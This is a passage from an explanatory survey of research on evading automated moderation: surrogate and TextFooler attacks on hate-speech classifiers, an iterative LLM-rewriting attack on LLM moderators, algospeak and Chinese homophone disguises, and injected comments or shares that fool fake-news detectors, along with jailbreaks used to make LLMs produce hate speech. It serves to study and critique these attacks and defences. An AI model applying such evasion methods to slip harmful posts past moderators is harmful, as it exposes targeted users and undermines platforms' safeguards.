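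The attacks started from 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all caught. The attacker could see the classifiers' scores. TextFooler was the most successful of the five methods tested, getting 96.6% to 97.5% of the texts through. Paraphrasing with a small language model got 82% to 94% through with only 11 to 19 queries per text.

Annotators then checked a sample of the altered texts to see whether they were still hateful and still about the same group. Only 35% to 44% of the paraphrases passed both checks, compared with 73% to 93% of TextFooler's texts. Paraphrasing had an 82% success rate against Perspective, but only 35% of the sample still counted as hate, so the real success rate was about 29%. TextFooler's main fault was replacing the name of the group. When the researchers prevented this, 95% to 100% of the sampled texts remained hateful, and the attack's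 success rate fell only to between 85% and 96%.

The next table compares TextFooler's direct attacks with attacks through a surrogate. The last two columns show how many of the texts prepared on the surrogate got past the real detector when each was tried once.

| Target | Direct attack | Queries per text | Through a RoBERTa surrogate | Through a BERT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 329 | 47.1% | 37.8% |
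| OpenAI's moderation service | 97.4% | 222 | 32.7% | 25.4% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 207 | 49.6% | 20.8% |

The surrogates gave the same answer as their targets on 93% to 96% of texts held back from training, but far fewer of the attacks transferred than this agreement would suggest. TextFooler stops as soon as the surrogate's decision flips, so every finished text is a borderline case, where two models are most likely to give different answers. If the surrogate scores the altered post at 0.48, the target may well score it at 0.60.

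The two surrogates of TweetHate agreed with it almost equally often (95.5% and 93.3%), yet attacks prepared on the RoBERTa surrogate transferred more than twice as well as those prepared on the BERT surrogate. TweetHate is itself a RoBERTa model, which probably explains the difference. An attacker who correctly guesses what type of model a platform uses therefore has an advantage. White-box attacks on the surrogate helped less, adding at most five percentage points.

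A surrogate also takes far fewer queries to prepare than XARELLO. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on about 5,800 of the target's answers. Against Perspective, each text then needed one query instead of 329, so the surrogate would save as many queries as its training used after about 18 texts. A surrogate trained on only 100 answers still got 23.3% of the texts past TweetHate. Retraining the target would make a surrogate less accurate, but an attacker could train a new one with a modest number of queries.

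The paper's main claim is that surrogates make attacks 13 to 21 times faster. For Perspective, the time per text fell from 37.9 seconds to 2.8. But against TweetHate, which the researchers ran on their own computer, the surrogate was slightly slower than a direct attack (2.0 seconds against 1.75). Surrogates save time by avoiding the wait for a remote service, since the search itself takes just as many trials.

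The test favoured the attacker, because the 120 texts came from the same collection as the surrogates' training texts, and most of them were probably in the training set. Fewer texts might transfer if an attacker wanted to post about something new. Collecting answers to train a surrogate is also conspicuous, and Shen and colleagues suggest that platforms watch for users who submit many similar texts.

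### What a reproduction found in 2026

In 2026, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated these experiments. On the same 120 texts, most success rates against Perspective and TweetHate came within one percentage point of the originals. However, the choice of texts had made the attacks look somewhat too successful. Shen and colleagues had used a lower threshold for OpenAI's service when selecting the texts (0.055) than when judging the attacks (0.37), so six of the 120 texts already passed at the higher threshold unaltered, and others were probably close to it. With a fresh random sample, success rates were about six percentage points lower on average, though the ranking of the attacks hardly changed.

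Surrogates worked about as well as before, agreeing with their targets 92% to 95% of the time. Attacks prepared on them got 20% to 60% of the original 120 texts through, and 21% to 52% of the fresh sample. Rate limits made the surrogates' speed advantage much larger. The free version of Perspective accepted one request per second, so a direct attack took more than five minutes per text. An attack using a surrogate took less than six seconds, including the single query to Perspective.

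The biggest change was in how much hate speech the models wrote. Using the same prompts and jailbreaks, the researchers got no hateful text from GPT-4 Turbo or from two OpenAI models released in 2025, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. GPT-3.5 produced 455 hateful texts, down from 1,079. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, produced 1,253, more than any other. An attacker can choose the model that complies most often, so refusals by the others may not hinder the attack much. The refusals also show only that these models withstood two old jailbreaks.

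A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the new texts because there were too many to label by hand. It agreed with the human labels on 86% of the original collection, and most of its errors were harmless texts labelled as hateful. The counts of hateful texts are therefore approximate, but this hardly affects the contrast between zero and 1,253.

OpenAI had since replaced its moderation model. The reproduction tested the September 2024 version of the new model, omni-moderation, and found it slightly more robust. The table gives attack success rates on the original 120 texts.

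| Attack | Older model | omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| TextBugger (typos and synonyms) | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| TextFooler, group names protected | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% |

The attacks' success rates rose by about five points on average. Most of the improvement came from the attack that leaves group names unchanged. This attack matters most because its output nearly always remains hateful. Unrestricted TextFooler improved a little, but it often succeeded by changing whom the text was about, and a detector for hate against protected groups may be right to accept such a text.

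### EvoHarmBench: revising one instruction for many posts

HateBench targeted specialised classifiers, most of them fairly small. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM moderators against an attacker that learns by revising an instruction shared by a whole group of similar posts, rather than revising each post separately. A trick that works for one advertisement can then be reused for many similar ones.

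The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, started from 5,002 real posts on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each post had escaped moderation until a user reported it, and each contained a disguise, such as a homophone or a split character. The posts are divided roughly equally among five categories: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that tries to draw users away from the platform. Two professional moderators labelled each post, and a third checked their labels. A clustering program then sorted the posts by meaning into 229 groups of 5 to 25.

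For each group, the test runs through these steps up to twelve times:

1. A language model rewrites every post according to the current instruction.
2. The moderator accepts or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model rates from 0 to 1 how recognisable the original harmful intent still is.
4. A language model reads the decisions, reasons and ratings and proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps only if the group's score rises.

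If b is 1 for an accepted rewrite and 0 for a blocked one, and c is the rating for intent, the two measures are:

group score = average of b × c

success rate = share of rewrites with b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5

Suppose a group has four posts. The moderator blocks one rewrite and accepts the others, which have intent ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The group score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.45. The success rate is 50%, because the rewrite rated 0.3 has lost too much of the original intent to count. Taking intent into account guards against the problem with softened insults, if the ratings are right.

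The thirteen moderators include seven leading general models, all from 2026. The table shows how many of the original posts each accepted and the success rate after twelve rounds of revision.

| Moderator | Original posts | After twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
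| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The average of 80.3% includes posts that the moderators would have accepted anyway. Revision raised the average by 42 points, mostly in the early rounds. Abuse got through least often (62.5%) and pornography most often (91.7%).

The other six moderators are three small open models from 2024 and 2025, each in its original form and in a version fine-tuned for safety. The attack's success rate against them averaged 91.2%. The fine-tuning used 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful, and made little difference. The success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but rose slightly for Qwen3-8B (from 91.2% to 91.4%) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (from 90.6% to 92.5%). Jian and colleagues conclude that learning from a fixed set of posts does little against an attacker who keeps revising. Their experiment supports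 this for small models trained on a small set of posts to answer only yes or no.

### What the 80% depends on

Every post in the test had already escaped a platform's moderation, so the results do not describe harmful posts in general. This selection also makes the first column more impressive, because the leading models blocked an average of 61.6% of posts that the platforms had let through. But Jian and colleagues included no harmless posts, so a model that blocked everything would get a perfect result, and the test can't show how many harmless posts the leading models would have blocked.

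The moderators' instructions matter for the same reason. The advertising prompt included an instruction to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient. A stricter prompt would probably lower the figures in both columns and block more harmless posts. The prompts are less likely to explain the gap between the columns, because both tests used the same ones.

The simulated attacker also has the advantage of seeing the moderator's reason for every decision, which most users lack, whereas a platform may tell a user little more than that a post broke a rule. The program scores each instruction on the same posts it used to improve that instruction, so the instruction may do less well on new posts of the same kind.

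The intent ratings are another source of error. In a check of 438 accepted rewrites, people still saw the harmful intent in 84% of those rated 0.5 or higher, and in 77% of those rated lower. Jian and colleagues therefore regard their success rate as a cautious lower bound, because it leaves out many rewrites that people still recognise as harmful, but their own figures don't quite support this. If 84% of the counted successes are genuine, the reported 80.3% success rate falls to about 67%. Adding the low-rated rewrites could raise it to 83% at most, and only if the moderators had blocked nothing. For the small models, the same calculation gives 76% to 83%, below the reported 91.2%.

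The choice of rewriting model affects the result more than anything else. In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from 2025, did the rewriting, the comparing and the revising. Jian and colleagues chose it because it refuses less often than the leading models. They then swapped in other models and attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro again:

| Model that rewrites, compares and revises | Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
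|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

GPT-5.5 refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning for 79.5% of the requests. The low figure therefore reflects how often it didn't help and is weak evidence of Gemini's strength as a moderator. The swap also replaced the model that rates intent, so stricter or looser ratings may explain part of the difference. Since attackers can choose a permissive model, 73.0% is the more relevant figure for a platform, but it will change as the available models do.

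Jian and colleagues also tested transfer. They took 1,000 finished rewrites tuned on each of three moderators and submitted them to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the moderator they were tuned on. But the moderators accepted about a third of the original posts even without rewriting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, accepted 36.2% of the originals and 50.3% of the rewrites tuned on GPT-5.5, which suggests that much of what the attacker had learned from GPT-5.5 did not transfer.

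## Coded language invented by users

Social network users were inventing shared ways around moderation long before EvoHarmBench automated the process. If videos that mention suicide keep disappearing, somebody tries "unalive" instead, others notice that the video stayed up, and soon a large audience knows the word. Another example is "seggs", for "sex". Algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak", is wording altered so that other people understand it but automated moderation does not detect it. Fillies and colleagues include changes to spelling, sound, vocabulary and grammar, as well as emoji, as long as the intended readers can still recover the meaning.

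### What algospeak is not

| Wording | Who should understand it | Who should miss it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algospeak | As many people as possible | Automated moderation | Users copy wordings that seem to work |
| Machine-made adversarial example | Readers of one post | One classifier | A program searches for changes that lower a score |
| Slang | Members of a group, often everyone | Nobody in particular | Habit, play and the wish to belong |
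| Dog whistle | One part of the audience | The rest of the audience | A speaker picks words with a second meaning for supporters |

TextFooler can try hundreds of substitutes and measure how each one changes the classifier's score, whereas a TikTok user sees only that a video disappeared or got few views, and has to guess why. Learning this way is slow and often unreliable, but once a word like "unalive" becomes popular, thousands of people can use it without testing anything.

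Slang can look the same as coded language and differ only in purpose. People can also keep using a coded word when its original purpose no longer applies. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, noticed people saying aloud that someone had "unalived himself", when there was no algorithm to evade.

A dog whistle is meant to get past people, so it fails if outsiders understand it. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate-speech research, defines it as coded political language that wins support from one group without provoking another, and gives the debate over public toilets and trans women as an example. The paper treats algospeak separately. Unlike a dog whistle, algospeak loses part of its audience when outsiders don't understand it.

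Many posts in algospeak also break no rule. An adversarial example has to start from a post whose true label is 1, such as an insult. A video about preventing suicide has the true label 0, so replacing "suicide" with "unalive" doesn't make it an adversarial example, even if the speaker avoids a false alarm that would have taken the video down.

### What happened when Instagram restricted tags

Instagram once blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders, and users responded by respelling them. Chancellor and colleagues studied the respellings in *#thyghgapp* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the respelled tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community of people with eating disorders.

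According to the university's headline, banning words also "makes it worse". That is hard to establish from this comparison, because the people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most unwell. The ban clearly didn't end the conversation, though. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations first, or having the search box offer terms related to recovery.

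In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, a follow-up study of over two million Instagram posts, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They also point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity. Some of the later spellings may therefore have been closer to slang, since a user who only wants to avoid a blocked tag has little reason to keep inventing new spellings.

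Short videos give users more places to hide a message. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms, users respell them, and users then move part of the message into pictures and altered song lyrics. Viewers in the community recognise these easily, but a text-only classifier does not receive them as input.

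### Why TikTok creators use it

In June 2022, researchers compiled 70 algospeak terms from news articles and social media posts and searched TikTok for each. They contacted 198 creators who had used one of the terms and interviewed 19 of them. The interviewees were aged 19 to 32, had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and included sex educators, comedians, a pole dancer and a business coach.

Most of the creators started using algospeak after TikTok restricted a video they considered harmless. One creator who makes educational videos about sexual assault wrote out the word "harassment", and TikTok took the video down for harassment. Another said their video about LGBTQ+ issues reached TikTok's recommendation page only on the eleventh attempt, after they had changed many words to algospeak.

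Several of the creators thought TikTok could now recognise "s3x", so people had moved on to "seggs", and one expected it to learn "seggs" too. The creators considered new words such as "unalive" safer than respellings. When written words stopped working, some turned to emoji, gestures or whispering. A few captioned harmless videos of people in light clothing "fake body", hoping to stop the system from misclassifying the videos as nudity.

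TikTok certainly knew some of the coded terms, because searches for three of the 70, including "sewer slide" for "suicide", returned a crisis helpline or a reminder of the platform's rules instead of videos.

The interviews are better evidence of what creators believe than of what TikTok does. The researchers had no access to moderation records and recruited only people who already used algospeak. One creator thought others were overusing algospeak and asked whether they really believed TikTok was checking for a particular topic. Dash similarly says of "unalive" that people may avoid a word because they assume the platform punishes it, and then nobody finds out whether it does.

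Wrongful restrictions harm some users more than others. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes algospeak as a form of resistance by people whose income depends on being seen. In an interview with the University of Illinois, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun said TikTok's practices disproportionately affect users who are already marginalised. She calls their response "linguistic self-censorship".

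### Misspellings that people really wrote

Attack programs follow rules for misspelling, such as swapping two letters. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked instead for spellings people had already used. They collected over 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts and comments on news sites, and built a program called ANTHRO to group the words by sound.

ANTHRO extends Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO can keep more than one opening letter, and it treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". It then discards words that are too many edits away from the original. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" share the code DI630 and are two edits apart, so they count as variants of one word. ANTHRO's collection grew to more than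 600,000 variants.

Most of the misspellings produced by the attack programs DeepWordBug and TextBugger rarely appear in real comments. Le and colleagues generated variants of about 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million news comments. They found 0.27% of DeepWordBug's variants, 7.1% of TextBugger's and 55.7% of ANTHRO's. ANTHRO's variants were more likely to appear because it contains only spellings that people had already written.

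Spellings invented by people were also harder to clean up. The cleaning step replaced accented and lookalike characters and then ran a spelling corrector. The next table gives the share of abusive texts that BERT and RoBERTa failed to detect, averaged over three datasets.

| Source of the spellings | Without extra cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 51% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 81% | 66% |
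| ANTHRO | 80% | 74% |

DeepWordBug did badly after cleaning because the version tested relied on lookalike characters. Spelling correctors handle common typing errors well, but people can repeat any letter as often as they like, turning "dirty" into "diiirty" or "dirrrrrty".

These success rates still come from a machine search. ANTHRO supplies the spellings, but the attack ranks the words and picks whichever spelling lowers the score most, which an ordinary user can't do. A separate test on 200 toxic comments shows how much this matters. When Le and colleagues replaced up to half of the words with randomly chosen human spellings, Perspective's result fell from 0.95 to 0.82. When a program searched among human and machine-made spellings for the most damaging ones, it fell to 0.12. (They call the measure precision, but since every comment was toxic, it is presumably the share that Perspective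 caught.)

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set that comes closer to what a platform would see. They took toxic comments from a public collection, used a BERT model to find the most important word in each, and replaced it with a human-written spelling from ANTHRO, without checking which spelling would best fool a detector. Crowd workers compared the altered comments with the originals, and 1,339 of 2,120 passed the checks.

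With the threshold at 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the clean comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. BERT was the next best model on the altered comments and caught 55.7%. Perspective was the least accurate model on the clean comments, so the ranking on clean text was a poor guide to the ranking on misspelled text. Like EvoHarmBench, NoisyHate contains no harmless posts, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

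Ye and colleagues also suggest that Perspective has become resistant to machine-made attacks but is still vulnerable to human spellings. In 2022 they resubmitted four comments from older studies and, like Gröndahl and colleagues in 2018, got much higher scores than the original studies reported. This is weak evidence, because there were only four comments, they had been public for years, and two of them were Hosseini and colleagues' handmade respellings, not machine-made attacks. The results after cleaning in the table above are much better evidence that human spellings are harder to deal with.

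### Homophones and emoji in Chinese

Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a writer can replace an insult with harmless words that sound almost the same. One comment on the Chinese platform RedNote translates as "This building is sheltered from the wind", but in Chinese it sounds almost like "This idiot has gone crazy".

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced such disguises automatically by replacing 30% of the characters in 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, with homophones or emoji. If no emoji matched a word's meaning, the program chose one by sound, such as a grass emoji for a swear word that sounds like the Chinese word for "grass". GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over offensive and inoffensive sentences, fell from 0.80 to 0.73 with homophones and 0.75 with emoji.

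Those replacements came from fixed dictionaries. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) argue that people are more inventive and often choose characters that sound only roughly similar. They collected 500 real RedNote comments with sound-based replacements. Half were offensive, and the others contained wordplay or typing errors.

| Model and instruction | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) |
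|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 157 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, with the pronunciation added | 125 | 9 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI's reasoning model) | 114 | 19 |

GPT-4o did worse when it reasoned step by step because it reasoned about the literal text. It looked for homophones in the comment about the building, found none, and concluded that the comment described a building.

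Writing out the pronunciation in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, helped a little. In Xiao and colleagues' results, adding pinyin to the Chinese instructions also raised GPT-4o's F1 on homophones from 0.727 to 0.741, although they concluded that pinyin made every model worse. Both studies therefore found a small benefit for GPT-4o.

Real comments seem harder than generated ones. GPT-4o's errors in the first row of the table give an F1 of 0.68 on Xiao and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.73 for their homophones. The comments came from different places, so the disguise may not explain the whole gap. Both studies used models that are now old, and the leading models of 2026 did better on the disguised Chinese posts in EvoHarmBench.

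It is easier to train a model to flag disguised words than to interpret them. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only ten disguised examples. For two kinds of disguise, detection rose from under 60% to over 98%, but the share of normal text that the model flagged rose from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers who checked its answers found that it still couldn't interpret the disguised words, and it had apparently learned to treat odd-looking text as toxic.

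That shortcut causes errors because harmless posts use the same forms. For example, "SR" can abbreviate the Chinese for "killing someone" or "birthday". *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) presents a method meant to limit these errors. It restores possible toxic words from their sound, then filters out the restorations that are probably wrong.

Good results on homophones tell us little about how well a language model detects dog whistles. A model can decode the RedNote comment by recovering the hidden insult, but a remark about public toilets contains no hidden word. Whether the remark is a dog whistle depends on who says it, to whom, and what that audience has heard before. *Stronger Together* proposes that linguists could use topic models, which group texts by subject, along with close analysis of political language to work out a speaker's intention. Even then, a moderator that saw only the post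 would lack most of the evidence.

### Being understood and being detected

Every disguise risks losing readers as well as the classifier. Fillies and colleagues, all three of them at Stanford, turned this trade-off into a model. If d is the number of altered words in a sentence, the share of readers who still understand it is roughly:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − β)))

At d = β, half the readers understand. The value of α sets how sharply understanding drops around that point. A community that shares a lot of background has a higher β, because its members can follow heavier disguises. The probability D(d) that a moderator flags the sentence also falls as d rises. A writer who wants to reach as many people as possible should choose the d that maximises:

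U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Suppose that with two altered words 80% of readers understand a post and the moderator flags it 70% of the time. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. With three, the figures might be 60% and 40%, which gives 0.36, and with four, 20% and 20%, which gives 0.16. Three is the best choice, although it loses two readers in five. (All these figures are invented.)

To test the model, a researcher applied each of seven strategies to the study's 20 false claims about COVID-19 at five levels, altering from about 10% to about 50% of the words, which gave 700 items. The seven language models classified each item as misinformation or not and tried to restore the original words. A restoration counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

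The table shows where the fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini cross 50%.

| Strategy | Altered words before half the claims escape | Altered words before half the restorations fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Misspelling that makes another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spelling | More than 5 | More than 5 |
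| Nonsense spelling | More than 5 | More than 5 |

Code words hid the claims with the fewest alterations, but a single unfamiliar code word cut correct restoration to 40%. Taken literally, the figures suggest that a writer who uses code words becomes unclear to readers well before evading the moderator. Only misspellings that make another real word leave a range, from 4.2 to 4.6 altered words, in which most claims escape detection and most words are still recoverable. These figures are rough, because the restoration curves often fit poorly and an appendix to the paper puts the detection threshold for code words at 3.7 instead of 2.7.

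A bigger problem is that language models took the place of human readers. The models had to restore the exact words, which is harder than understanding a sentence. If "vaccine" becomes "the jab", most readers know what the writer means, but a model that restores it as "injection" fails. This probably explains why paraphrases look almost as incomprehensible as code words.

The code words were also new, because a researcher had made them up for the test. "Unalive" would have failed too on the day somebody invented it. It works now because its audience has learned it, which the model represents as a higher β. That fits the TikTok creators' view that new words work best, provided their followers know them. But once a word is that widely known, it also appears in the text that developers use to train the next classifier.

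### Should a classifier get credit for decoding it?

A classifier that recognises "unalive" as "suicide" closes a gap that abusive users could exploit. Telling someone to "unalive" themselves does the same harm as using the plain word, and a moderator that misses it fails the person targeted. TikTok could show a helpline to people who searched for "sewer slide" only because it recognised the term. Dash points out that code words also defeat the filters people set up to avoid distressing subjects, and a filter that recognised the codes would work again.

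The creators in the interviews would see it differently. Many of them discuss suicide, sex or abuse to educate people or to talk about their own lives, and they switched to algospeak because the plain words had got harmless videos restricted. If TikTok's system decodes "seggs" but still can't distinguish sex education from pornography, it will wrongly restrict such videos again.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different posts. Here is how a classifier that reacts to the word "suicide" itself would treat four of them before and after it learns "unalive":

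| Post | Correct decision | Before decoding | After decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse with the plain word | Flag | Flags it | Flags it |
| Abuse with "unalive" | Flag | Misses it | Flags it |
| Prevention advice with the plain word | Allow | Flags it | Flags it |
| Prevention advice with "unalive" | Allow | Allows it | Flags it |

Teaching a classifier what a coded word means can help it catch abuse, but it can also make the classifier wrongly flag harmless posts that use the same word. A robustness test that contains only toxic comments, as NoisyHate does, would measure the improvement but not the new errors. If most people who write "unalive" are discussing suicide responsibly, an update that decodes the word could raise the classifier's robustness score while causing it to make more mistakes overall.

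So a classifier's credit for catching coded abuse should depend on how it handles harmless posts that use the same words. Guo and colleagues' test meets this standard better than most, because half of its comments are harmless and contain the same kinds of replacement. A classifier has improved if it catches more of the abusive comments without flagging more of the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini's ten training examples mostly made it flag more comments of both kinds.

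Even a perfectly accurate classifier only applies the platform's rules correctly, so users who think a rule is unjust have no reason to welcome it. Xiao and colleagues trace the spread of homophones in Chinese partly to censorship based on lists of forbidden words, and a model that decodes insults could decode political criticism just as well.

Platform rules often allow the suicide prevention advice and sex education that users want to post, but classifiers flag it by mistake. The more useful fix in these cases is to stop flagging plain words such as "suicide" in harmless posts. Users would then have less reason to write "unalive", although those who have come to fear the plain word might need persuading that it was safe to use again.

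## Attacks through comments, sharing patterns and evidence

In a context attack, the attacker leaves the post unchanged and alters other material that the classifier uses: the replies, the record of who shared the post, or the documents that a fact-checking program retrieves. Suppose a rumour detector flags a post that falsely claims a town's fountain turned green overnight, partly because three replies express doubt. The attack succeeds if a stranger adds replies that make the detector return "no rumour".

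The attacker therefore doesn't have to be the author. Anyone who can reply to a post can try to keep it from being flagged as false, or try to get somebody else's true story flagged. Synonym swaps and rewrites are harder to test because the original label may no longer be correct for the changed text. Attacks through comments and shares avoid this problem, since they don't change whether the story is true. In BODEGA's rumour tests, however, the attack programs could alter every post in a thread, whereas a real attacker can't edit other people's replies.

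### Why detectors look beyond the post

Rewriting a story in a sober tone can fool a classifier that judges by style, so developers add context, such as comments, sharing patterns and evidence. This context may contain information about the story's truth that the text lacks.

| Context | Why it helps | What a stranger can add | What a stranger can't normally do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies and comments | Readers express doubt or post corrections | More comments | Change other people's comments |
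| Sharing network | Real and fake stories tend to attract different audiences, and bots often share fakes | Shares from accounts they control | Remove other people's shares |
| Retrieved evidence | The program can compare the claim with outside facts | Pages on sites that accept contributions | Change pages on closed sites |

A new post also has no replies or shares to analyse. For stories it can't classify confidently, the detector in *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) simulates them with language-model agents that pass the story on to one another. Attackers can't add accounts to this simulated audience, but they could still reword the story to influence the agents.

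### MALCOM: one comment under the article

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, trained a program to write comments that change a detector's verdict on the article above them. Its generator produces a comment one word at a time from the article, the words so far and some random numbers. Training minimises the sum of four penalties with equal weight:

L = L_language + L_style + L_topic + L_attack

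L_language is large when the generator predicts the words of real comments badly. L_style is large when a second network, trained to tell real comments from generated ones, succeeds. L_topic measures how far the comments stray from the subjects of the articles' titles. L_attack is large when the detector's answer differs from the one the attacker wants, and the generator is trained to reduce it using the detector's gradients. Without L_style and L_topic, the quality of the comments soon fell, and the generator ended up repeating a few words.

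In one test, the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" made a detector classify a real *Guardian* article as fake. Most of the tests instead tried to make detectors return "real". These tests used celebrity news from GossipCop and rumours from the PHEME collection, and the articles had no other comments. In the white-box test, the comment generator trained against the detector it attacked. In the black-box test, Le and colleagues tried the same comments on five other detectors. The table shows how often the detectors returned "real", with the black-box figures averaged over the five.

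| Comment added | GossipCop, white-box | GossipCop, black-box | PHEME, white-box | PHEME, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (presumably none) | 42% | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| Real comment copied from another article | 50% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| The copied comment with a key word replaced | 80% | 82% | 96% | 82% |
| MALCOM | 98% | 92% | 97% | 86% |

The baseline is high because most articles in both collections are real. In the black-box tests, MALCOM raised the share by 38 and 32 percentage points, much less than the figures of 92% and 86% suggest. Copying a real comment, which requires no generator, achieved about half of that gain on GossipCop and nearly two thirds on PHEME.

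In the black-box test, the attacker also had the detectors' training data. Le and colleagues argue that this is fairly realistic because reliable labels are scarce and fact-checkers publish them, but they acknowledge that a real attacker's data would only partly overlap with the detectors'. Genuine comments make the attack harder, but on articles with up to 20 of them, MALCOM kept its white-box success rate at 80% or more by adding two comments for every five genuine ones.

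They then put a filter in front of the detectors to remove comments that were off topic or had more than one suspicious spelling. This stopped many of the comments with altered words, but MALCOM's comments passed the spelling check more often than real ones did. The spelling check removed about a third of the real comments, so a platform using it would block comments from many ordinary users.

Crowd workers correctly judged whether a comment was machine-written 61% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, although that result rests on only 46 answers. A classifier trained to recognise MALCOM's style reached 68% accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Koren, Underwood and colleagues report 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic comments, but they don't explain how they measured it.

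### Cheaper comments

Koren and colleagues reused comments written by people, so a detector of machine-written text would be useless against their attack. They measured each comment's influence by how far it moved the fake-news detector's confidence when it was the only comment under its own article. To make a fake article pass as real, they added an influential comment from a real article. A single comment chosen this way matched or beat MALCOM in nearly every test, including those where they measured influence on a surrogate.

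Attackers can also use a language model to write new comments. Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, used an explanation method to find the words that most affected a detector, then had a language model write a believable comment containing them. Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *CogniDir*, used no information from the detector. They asked three open models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters, for comments that distorted facts, confused the logic or appealed to emotion, and added six comments to each story.

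On Chinese posts from Weibo, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.73 for dEFEND, a detector also used in MALCOM's tests. It fell from 0.90 to 0.37 for Dual-CAN, another detector, and from 0.83 to 0.28 for Qwen2.5-32B, a language model. The last two scores are worse than guessing, so the comments must have pushed these models towards the wrong answer. The test had only 182 stories, but the drops are too large to be due to chance in sampling.

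Tong and colleagues also varied the number of comments. The average "attack success rate" rose from 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. The 14.5% must be ordinary errors, so three comments added about 14 points. Emotional comments worked best. Comments that distorted facts worked worst, perhaps because a detector can more easily check them against the story.

Some rumour detectors use the whole tree of replies, including who answered whom. *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them against an attack that adds as many as 50 messages written by GPT-3.5. Each message had to stay on the broad topic but differ as much as possible from the original post. The attack program attached each one to the most connected part of the tree and stopped as soon as the detector returned "non-rumour".

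The average tree had 1,111 posts in the Twitter data and 816 in the Weibo data, so 50 messages made up about 5% of a typical tree. On Weibo, the accuracy of a detector called GACL fell from 92% to 49%, while that of another, GARD, fell by less than two points when the attacker prepared the messages on a different detector. The attack targeted only rumours, which made up half the data. If the 49% covers both rumours and non-rumours, nearly every rumour got past GACL. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that trains a detector to rely more evenly on all the replies. With this defence, GACL's accuracy under the same attack was 85%.

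### Shares from accounts with a good record

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, attacked detectors that use data on who shared a story. These detectors are graph neural networks that link each user to the posts that user has shared, and represent each post partly by combining the numbers for the users who shared it.

A simplified detector shows why this is open to attack. Suppose it rates each account by the share of fake stories among its earlier posts, and flags a story if the average rating of its sharers exceeds 0.5. Three accounts rated 0.8 have shared the claim about the fountain, so the average is 0.8. If two accounts that have shared only real news now share it too, the average falls to 2.4 / 5 = 0.48, and the story passes. With 100 original sharers, the attacker would need 60 such accounts. (Real detectors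 learn more complicated ways to combine the accounts.)

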